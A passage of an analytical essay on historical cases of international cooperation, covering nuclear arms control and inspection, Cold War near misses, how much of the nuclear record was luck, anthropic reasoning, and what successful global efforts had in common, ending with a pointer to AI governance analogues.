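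The United States exploded two atomic bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll that July, while the talks continued. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he might well have refused any plan that stopped it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

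### Smaller agreements

After this failure, the rivals made progress mainly with narrower measures that required little trust. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's letters. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow.

They had also been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests for years. The main obstacle was underground tests, which could be hard to distinguish from earthquakes without visiting the site. In March 1963 Kennedy told reporters that the remaining argument was over whether to have seven inspections or three. The governments couldn't agree, so they left underground tests out of the treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed that August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under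 water, which each side could detect from a distance. By the following month, Kennedy said, more than 90 governments had signed it.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did little to slow the arms race. Most of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place after it, nearly all of them underground.

Governments also tried to prevent anyone from firing a weapon without permission. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* explains that military officers might at first have been physically able to fire the weapons without a presidential order, and that Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority for emergencies. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American weapons in Europe, where allied forces had some loaded on their own aircraft. The locks block the arming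 circuit until someone enters the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. They protect against theft and rogue officers but not against a president who decides to attack.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

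Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Since the treaty took effect in 1970, no country has built its first bomb while complying with it.

Some of the countries that did not acquire nuclear weapons had other reasons. The United States had promised to defend West Germany and Japan, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop secret work on nuclear weapons. But as Tannenwald notes, Sweden and Switzerland had no such guarantee, and both had once assumed they would acquire the bomb. The treaty probably made it easier for countries like these to give up the idea, because each could see that its neighbours were doing the same.

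### How inspectors account for nuclear material

A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so inspectors try to account for all of a country's nuclear material.

1. The government declares its material and the places where it is kept.
2. Operators divide each plant into zones and record everything that enters or leaves them.
3. At intervals, they stop work and measure what is there.
4. Inspectors compare the records with the result, weighing containers and taking samples to check the operators' measurements.
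5. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has moved the material.

The amount unaccounted for is

missing = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg, it should have 520 kg. If inspectors find 515 kg, 5 kg is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb.

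In a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% could hide the loss of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore rely on cameras and seals as well as measurements.

Even perfect accounting covers only the material that inspectors know about. Iraq was a member of the NPT. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at the same site. Outsiders learned the scale of this programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away.

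In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a country declares more of its nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to more places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to remove completely.

North Korea was a different kind of failure, because inspectors did catch the discrepancy in its declaration. In 1992 its government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion in 1990. Some of the plutonium from a reactor slowly turns into americium, so chemists can measure the americium in a sample to estimate when the plutonium was separated. The samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. In 1993 it refused to let inspectors see two suspected waste sites and threatened to leave the treaty.

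North Korea froze its plutonium production in 1994 under a deal with the United States, but then secretly pursued uranium enrichment. The deal collapsed in 2002 when the United States accused it of enriching uranium. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Outsiders first saw an enrichment plant there in 2010, when officials showed one to a visiting American scientist. So inspectors missed the uranium program, and although they found evidence of the plutonium program, nobody was able to make North Korea stop.

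### Counting launchers

The superpowers each already had thousands of warheads, which were hard to count because a warhead is small enough to hide in a shed. In their first strategic arms limitation agreement, SALT I of 1972, they therefore limited launchers, the underground silos and submarine tubes that fire long-range missiles. Each side counted the other's launchers from satellites, and both agreed not to interfere with the satellites or deliberately conceal launchers from them.

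The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, and the number of American strategic warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

Later treaties closed much of this gap. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, while inspectors watched. START I, signed in 1991, cut long-range forces and required regular inspections. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. At a base, inspectors received a list of its missiles and the number of warheads on each. They chose one missile, the hosts opened its nose with the warheads under covers, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. A government that lied about many missiles would have risked exposure at each inspection.

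The inspectors did not count every warhead. New START excluded warheads in storage and those for shorter-range weapons, and it counted each bomber as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry.

These treaties were only part of the reason arsenals shrank. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction came in the 1990s, just after the Cold War ended, although officials often credit recent agreements. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty or inspections. Each announced his own cuts and relied on the other to follow.

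### After New START

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would respect the limits. It reported 1,549 warheads in its last declaration, in September 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*.

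The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which left the United States and Russia, the countries with the two largest arsenals, without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes an American official, Thomas DiNanno, who called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate", given China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons. Russia answered that Britain and France should then be included too. China refuses to negotiate cuts because it has far fewer warheads than either rival.

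The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw a need to start talks quickly. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was still no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

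On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* says their statement helped prepare the way for the INF Treaty and START I, so the new declaration could still lead to agreements. But the INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

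Russia and the United States could now increase their deployed forces fairly quickly. SIPRI expects that Russia may put more warheads on each missile and that the United States may do the same or reactivate empty launchers. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, but even if it had 1,000 by 2030, that would be only about a quarter of the present Russian or American stockpile. Outsiders will also know less about nuclear arsenals. Kristensen and Korda used to draw on data Russia and the United States declared under New START, and Britain and France have stopped publishing the size of their arsenals.

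The bargain behind the NPT is under strain too. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in exchange for progress on disarmament, but the nuclear powers are adding weapons instead. In May 2026 the treaty's members failed, for the third review conference in a row, to agree on a final document.

Nuclear weapons are therefore still a risk that governments must manage by continuing to exercise restraint. Russia, the United States, France and Britain keep between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Even the cuts of the 1990s are partly reversible, since the United States still stores about 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads.

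## How much of the nuclear record was luck?

Deterrence, the taboo and the weapons' limited usefulness help explain why governments chose not to use nuclear weapons. They do much less to explain why accidents and mistakes have not caused nuclear explosions. Since 1945 aircraft have dropped hydrogen bombs by accident, computers have given false warnings of attack, and a submarine crew out of contact with Moscow has had to guess whether a war had begun. Historians disagree about how close most such near misses came to disaster.

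### Goldsboro, 1961

Just after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber leaking fuel broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew died. The aircraft carried two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The breakup pulled the safety pins out of one bomb, much as a deliberate release would have. The bomb's timers ran, its parachute opened and it landed almost undamaged. The other bomb fell without a working parachute and buried itself in a field, where part of it still lies.

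Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, an American nuclear laboratory, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo that became public in 2013. The bomb with the parachute had four safety devices. Jones wrote that one did not work in the air and that the aircraft's breakup had defeated two more, leaving only a low-voltage switch. He thought a short circuit during the breakup could plausibly have thrown that switch, and that the bomb could then have exploded.

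The switch held, and engineers can say that the design did its job, because designers give a bomb several safety devices in case some fail. But Jones concluded that this model was not safe enough to carry on constant airborne alert. Searchers found the switch on the second bomb pointing to "armed", though a later examination suggested that the impact had turned the indicator without closing the circuit. An explosion would have been an accident on American soil rather than a use in war, but it could have led to nuclear war if somebody in Washington had mistaken it for a Soviet attack.

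### Submarine B-59, 1962

On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo.

Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept unit, gave the account that made the incident famous. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) quotes him as saying that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, raged that they would die but sink the Americans too. In Orlov's account, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted another officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

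Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said the crisis came later, when B-59 was already on the surface. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes his account. According to Ketov, Savitsky climbed to the conning tower at night and met searchlights, low-flying aircraft and cannon fire. He thought war had started, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and he called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

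Ketov was not on board, and Orlov was not on the tower. Arkhipov was on the tower, but in his only public account, a talk in 1997, he avoided the subject of nuclear use and left out his own part. He said only that the captain could have dived by instinct, and that once they were underwater nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at them or around them.

In 2002 the Archive's director, Thomas Blanton, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as the Lawrence Journal-World reported in *Papers*. The evidence is too thin to support that claim, but it does suggest that a frightened captain had a nuclear weapon within reach and that a calmer officer happened to be beside him. If Savitsky had fired, Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond. This may not have been the only such moment. Savranskaya (2005) concludes in *New sources on the role of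 Soviet submarines* that bad communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using their nuclear torpedoes more than once.

### The NORAD false alarm, 1979

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, falsely showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later director of the CIA. In Gates's account, Colonel William Odom woke his superior Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski knew the president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. He didn't wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter,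 Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

Attack-simulation software that NORAD had been using to test its computers had somehow reached the live display. Twelve days later Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for the president. Officers had noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing, and in less than six minutes had correctly judged the warning false. Fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Brown assured Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

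Other accounts contradict Brown. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. According to a later National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning appeared that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes. NORAD's commander also acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact fault.

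### Petrov's decision, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as the flames of a launch.

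The alarm was more dangerous because relations with Washington were already very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Most of what we know about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave after the Soviet Union collapsed. He said he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He also admitted relying partly on gut feeling.

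It is unclear what would have happened if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack. The Russian mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that Soviet leaders would never have considered a nuclear response based on a single warning system. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because the Americans also checked satellite warnings against radar. If it is true, Petrov spared his superiors a few minutes of alarm, during which they would probably have noticed what he had noticed.

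### Did the safeguards work?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan treats such incidents as signs of organisational failure. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which failures in a complex, fast-acting system eventually combine in ways its designers did not foresee. Extra safeguards can make this worse by adding parts that interact. The 1979 alarm fits the theory well because it came from a test meant to keep the warning system reliable. Sagan also argues that officials learned too little, blaming a wrong tape or a cheap chip and telling themselves that the system was sound, even though the same alarm might have ended much worse in a political crisis or during a Soviet missile test.

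The cheap chip was the suspected cause of another false alarm. On 3 June 1980 the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles approaching from submarines and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews started their engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, explained the fault. NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by constantly sending them an attack message with zeros for the number of missiles, and a bad circuit had begun replacing some zeros with twos. NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending, so its own staff saw nothing wrong.

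That is poor design, but Hart and Goldwater firmly denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. The machines had erred and people had corrected them, so in their view the whole system had worked. They also counted how often officers met to assess a warning, and how far each one went:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| To evaluate a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
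| Threat assessment, with more senior officers | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 | 0 |

The president's conference had never met for a real or suspected attack. One of the four threat assessments followed a radar report of a missile off Oregon on 3 October 1979. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. These checks did not feel routine, at least to the people involved. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) records that Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left.

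Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, extends the senators' view to the whole period since 1945. He examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge of the weapons had almost always been careful, and that no incident had come very close. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, says there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

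The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas objects that accounts like these leave out luck. By luck he means, roughly, that an explosion was avoided for reasons outside the control system, or even because that system broke down. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he points out that political and military leaders have long acknowledged such luck, but scholars have not accounted for it. Chatham House, a London institute, likewise concluded in its 2014 report *Too Close for Comfort* that individuals had sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying their instructions.

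By that definition, the four incidents differ. Officers at NORAD had the job of comparing the screens with the sensors, and they did it within minutes, so the 1979 alarm is good evidence for the officials' side. The blocked stairway on B-59 was luck, because nobody had planned it. Arkhipov's presence was luck too, since he could have sailed on any of the brigade's submarines. The Goldsboro switch was a planned safeguard, but if Jones was right about the wiring, it was also luck that no short circuit reached it.

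The same safeguard may also work less well when there is less time. In the late 1970s American planners adopted the option of launching missiles while a Soviet attack was still on its way. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, thought this weakened the earlier practice of waiting until an attack was certain.

### What 81 quiet years can show

Arguments about single incidents may never end, so it is tempting to rely on the overall record. Call a year quiet if nobody uses a nuclear weapon in war. If the yearly risk of use is always *p*, and one year's outcome does not affect the next, the chance of 81 quiet years in a row is

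(1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 99% |

The record is strong evidence against a risk of 5% a year, and it all but rules out forecasts as gloomy as C. P. Snow's. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between lower values. The chance of 81 quiet years is about 92% if the yearly risk is 0.1% and about 44% if it is 1%, so the record favours the lower value by only about two to one. Someone who began by thinking the two values equally likely should now put the chance of the lower one at 68%. Someone who began by thinking 1% three times as likely as 0.1% should still favour 1%. The choice matters because, over a century, disaster is unlikely at 0.1% a year but more likely than not at 1%.

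Real risk also varies a great deal from year to year. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, recalls that Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at "between one in three and even." Suppose that the risk of nuclear use was one in three in 1962 and 0.1% in each of the other 80 years. The chance of getting through all 81 would then be about 62%, the same as with a constant yearly risk of 0.6%, even though no single year had that risk. A forecast would depend almost entirely on how often crises like Cuba recur, and one such crisis in 81 years is too little evidence to estimate that.

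The years are not independent either. Leaders, warning systems and habits carry over from one year to the next, so 81 years contain fewer than 81 separate tests. People also react to scares. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, Kalanyos uses the 1983 war scare to suggest that a lucky escape can make decision-makers more careful. Risk may fall after a frightening year and gradually rise again as people forget it, and a constant *p* averages out these changes.

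### The anthropic shadow

The calculation may have a deeper flaw, called an observation selection effect. Nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone, so every observer will find a past without one, however likely it was. This problem is separate from a writer's choice of successful cases, and it would remain even if historians recorded every case fairly.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, tried to measure it. Let *P* be the probability that a catastrophe happens in some period, and *Q* the probability that humanity survives if it does. Given that people exist to look back, the probability that the catastrophe is in their past is

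*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

They use the example of a huge volcanic eruption with *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The eruption happens on 500 of them, and people survive on only 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with observers, of whom 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Observers who took 9% as the true risk would be too low by a factor of 5.5. The general formula for this factor is

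(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*,

and it grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should place no confidence in estimates from history of the risk of an event that would certainly have killed everyone.

They apply this to an argument about particle accelerators. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees reasoned that accelerators could not destroy the planet by making empty space collapse into a different state, because cosmic rays had caused more violent collisions for billions of years and the Earth was still here. But if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Max Tegmark and Bostrom later avoided this problem by using the Earth's formation date as evidence. If such collapses were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, whereas the Earth formed fairly late.

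The philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that some histories are impossible to observe, but denies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this biases estimates of risk from the historical record. Toby Crisford had already opposed the idea of such a bias in a 2022 essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*. The EA Forum's page *Anthropic shadow* lists the essay among several replies.

The planets show how such a reply can work. Suppose the probability of the eruption is 5% instead of 50%. Then 955 of the 1,000 planets have observers, and 950 of those have a quiet past. Nearly all observers have a quiet past in both cases, 99.5% if eruptions are rare and 91% if they are common. On its own, that difference would be almost no evidence of which case we are in. But more planets have observers if eruptions are rare, 955 compared with 550. Combining the two, 950 of the 1,000 planets have observers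 with a quiet past if eruptions are rare, and 500 do if they are common. The ratio is 1.9, the same as if we had ignored selection.

The reply depends on treating our own existence as evidence. Someone who takes our existence for granted will make only the first comparison, and the shadow will apply again. The philosopher John Leslie gave a well-known example against taking it for granted. A prisoner faces a firing squad and every shot misses. He could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. His argument seems persuasive for extinction too, though not all philosophers who study such reasoning accept it.

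For most nuclear dangers the dispute hardly matters. A war in which India and Pakistan fired a few dozen weapons would have left billions of people to record it, so *Q* and the correction factor would both be practically 1. Even if we redefined *Q* as the share of people left alive, a war that killed half of humanity would give a factor below 2. The absence of any nuclear use since 1945 is therefore ordinary evidence.

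Extinction is different because it would have left no observers. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, we can't infer anything about its probability from our survival. Even if Thomas is right that we can, surviving 81 years is only about twice as likely with a yearly risk of 0.1% as with a yearly risk of 1%.

### What near misses add

Survival is one fact, whereas near misses provide many, and people live to report them. They make it possible to split the yearly risk into

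*risk* = *r* × *q*,

where *r* is the number of serious incidents a year and *q* the chance that one of them leads to nuclear use. Suppose that one happens every ten years. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of ending in nuclear use, the risk is 0.1% a year, and if each has a 1 in 10 chance, it is 1%. Those are the two values that the quiet years could barely tell apart. The dispute between Sagan and Tertrais is largely about *q*, and investigators can work on *q* by asking which safeguards failed, which held, and whether one fault could have defeated several at once.

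They are working from an incomplete list. The B-59 commanders tried to keep their story quiet for almost 40 years, and governments are presumably still keeping other incidents secret. The political scientist Andrew Bennett argues that a more complete list could at least help set a lower bound on the risk. Setting that bound would require estimating *q* as well as counting incidents, since a long list of harmless false alarms could still mean a small risk.

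People can also fix the problems behind a near miss if they know it happened. After June 1980 NORAD changed the message format and installed a display of what it was sending to other command posts. It also opened a separate site for testing, so that a simulated attack would be less likely to reach the live screens again. The US Navy could not make similar fixes after B-59, because it did not know in 1962 that the submarine it was chasing had a nuclear torpedo.

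## What did the successes have in common?

A government can repair its own missile-warning computers, but it needs other countries' cooperation to prevent nuclear war or to permanently keep out a disease that travellers bring back from abroad. Economists call peace, a disease-free world and an intact ozone layer global public goods. Every country benefits from them, even if it contributes nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work and expense to others. A state can tax its citizens to make them contribute, but there is no world government to tax states, so an agreement between them lasts only if each has its own reasons to keep it.

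### Barrett's types of problem

How hard this is depends on whose effort decides the outcome. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett, the economist who explained the ozone treaty's trade rule, sorts global public goods on that basis. If *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are the efforts of each country, the world gets

- max(*q*₁, *q*₂, …) when the single best effort decides,
- min(*q*₁, *q*₂, …) when the weakest participant decides,
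- *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … when the total decides.

Mutual restraint is a fourth type. Barrett adds a fifth, coordination, in which countries only have to do the same thing as one another.

One country with a good enough rocket could deflect an asteroid for everybody. Barrett reasons that somebody will probably supply such a good if the country that gains most gains more than the whole cost (in *Cross-Cutting Issues*, International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006). If no country gains that much alone, a group has to agree on how to share the cost. Parts of the four historical cases are of this type, though none is wholly so. For example, once one laboratory had worked out why the Comets broke up, every manufacturer could use the answer.

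Smallpox eradication depended on the weakest participant, because one infected country could reinfect the rest. Money therefore had to reach the governments least able to do the work. The incentives were otherwise very good. At a discount rate of 3%, a permanent end to the yearly cost of smallpox was worth

$1.35 billion / 0.03 = $45 billion.

Barrett divides this by the $98 million of international aid and gets a benefit 459 times the cost. That leaves out the roughly $200 million that the affected countries spent, but with it the ratio is still about 150 to 1. He thinks donors gave so little because they didn't understand what a good investment it was.

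Protecting the ozone layer depended on the combined effort of all countries, so each was tempted to leave the work of cutting ozone-depleting chemicals to others. The trade rule countered that temptation once enough countries had joined, and the treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals had ratified it. In Barrett's view, the two rules together turned an enforcement problem into a coordination problem.

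The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly finds this explanation plausible but incomplete. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) asks why governments wrote such different treaties for CFCs and greenhouse gases. He points first to cost, since CFCs had fairly cheap substitutes. If he is right, the CFC treaty's design was strong partly because the problem was easier.

The non-use of nuclear weapons is an example of mutual restraint. As with smallpox, one country can spoil the result for everyone. But the last country with smallpox had a strong reason to get rid of it, whereas a country might gain an advantage from a weapon that its rivals had given up. Rivals therefore need a way to detect a breach and a reason to expect that the offender would lose more than it gained.

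Barrett treats civil aviation as a coordination problem. Under ICAO rules, pilots on international flights must speak English or the local language, and controllers must speak both. These rules need little enforcement, because a pilot who can't talk to the controller is in danger too. But common standards account for only part of aviation's safety, and much of the rest came from the work of national regulators, investigators and airlines.

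Barrett's summary of the types, which the research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduces, lists enforcement as a challenge for total-effort and mutual-restraint problems, and for weakest-link problems when coordination alone is not enough. Barrett wrote in slides on climate agreements that the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination.

Oil tankers show how governments can exploit this. Tankers used to fill their empty oil tanks with seawater for the return journey and then flush the oily water into the sea. From the 1920s governments tried to limit how much oil ships released, but they couldn't enforce the limits effectively. In the 1970s they agreed to require separate tanks for the seawater instead. A port inspector could easily see whether a ship had them, and ports could turn away ships that didn't. By November 2003 the agreement covered almost 97% of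 the world's tonnage, and Barrett describes compliance with the equipment rule as perfect.

Control of nuclear weapons is the least complete of the four successes, and the only one that still depends mainly on restraint between rivals who might gain by abandoning it. Barrett calls smallpox and ozone "relatively easy" and warns that they are not typical.

### Eight conditions

The types describe what countries had to achieve together but not what made it feasible. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* names several things that helped the Montreal Protocol, including a harm that was easy to explain, scientific consensus and reasonable substitutes. The table shows whether these and other likely conditions were present in each of the four cases.

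| Condition | Aviation | Ozone | Smallpox | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Yes | Partly; mostly forecasts | Yes | Yes, since Hiroshima |
| Agreed science | Usually, after an inquiry | Partly in 1987, firmer by 1988 | Yes, on the vaccine | On the damage, not on deterrence |
| Affordable substitute or tool | Yes, many separate fixes | Mostly after the treaty | Yes, a cheap vaccine | For most fighting, not for deterrence |
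| Few decisive actors | Few makers, many airlines | Yes | No | Yes |
| Verification | Yes | Yes, with gaps | Yes | Partial |
| Aligned interests of main powers | Yes | After bargaining | Yes | Only in avoiding nuclear war |
| Tolerable failures along the way | Yes | Yes, if corrected in time | Yes | Near misses only |
| Lasting institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but weakening |

All four cases had verification and a lasting institution, though both were weaker for nuclear weapons. The main powers also shared at least one important interest in each case. That interest could apparently be quite narrow, since they agreed on very little else during the Cold War.

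Each of the other conditions was missing from at least one success. The smallpox campaign had to succeed in every infected country, not just a few. The Montreal negotiators reached agreement before the science on the ozone hole was settled and before every use of CFCs had a ready substitute. Governments couldn't study past nuclear wars to learn how to prevent them, as investigators had studied crashes.

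Barrett has good reason to expect small numbers to help, because threats are more credible between a few countries. When two countries share a polluted lake, each can threaten to stop cleaning it if the other stops. In a large group, withdrawing to punish one country that cheats may hurt the remaining members more than it is worth, so the threat is less credible. The smallpox campaign didn't need a small group because it mostly had to help countries rather than punish them.

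Policy created several of the conditions. Governments required flight recorders, sent commissions to look for hidden smallpox and negotiated access to missile bases. The ozone treaty encouraged substitutes and gave reluctant governments a reason to join, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped to keep the number of nuclear powers small. But policy could not have created some of the other conditions. The smallpox virus lived only in people, and society can survive an air crash but might not survive a large nuclear war.

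When policy creates a condition, it is harder to tell whether that condition caused the success. Inspectors and permanent secretariats take years to establish, so efforts that collapse early rarely have them. All four cases may have them partly because those efforts had already lasted a long time.

### Technologies that people held back

*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from three other cases, which Korzekwa's AI Impacts colleague Jeffrey Heninger studied. In each, people passed up or delayed a technology that seemed very valuable.

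One form of geoengineering would scatter reflective particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Korzekwa roughly estimated that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Scientists and activists had effectively prevented even small experiments. Many countries blocked nuclear power stations or made them much more expensive, and American safety rules raised construction costs about tenfold. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made Covid-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier, but nobody ran one for the disease until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

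Geoengineering doesn't fit the table well. Opponents stopped the experiments even though they had no disaster to cite, the science on the risks was unsettled, and there was no dedicated international regulator. One of their arguments was that nobody had shown the method to be safe, but that was partly because they had opposed the research.

Korzekwa's explanation is a strong social norm, especially one backed by enforceable rules, a condition the table doesn't include. A company that infected volunteers without permission would be fined and lose its standing in medicine. The nuclear taboo is a similar norm. In a new field, a few respected scientists can set or break the norm. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate who had studied ozone, published a paper on cooling the planet with particles, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

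These cases are weaker evidence of self-control than the trillions at stake make them seem, because people find it easier to give up a technology when the profits would mostly go to someone else. Korzekwa's own main doubt is that it's unclear who could have collected the money. Pfizer would not necessarily have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month earlier, and much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power is better public health, which utilities can't charge for.

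The restraint may also have been a mistake. Korzekwa thinks that public support for current nuclear safety rules is badly misguided, and that blocking nuclear plants has sometimes caused thousands of deaths a year in a country. He notes that regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something good, so they have reason to be too cautious. Barrett counts an effort as a success only if it leaves the world better off. By that standard, the three cases show that societies can hold back a technology, but not that they choose the right technologies to hold back.

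### RAND's comparison

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), by Michael Vermeer of the American research institute RAND, compares four cases that did not all go well: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people already cite them as models for AI, so they aren't a random sample either.

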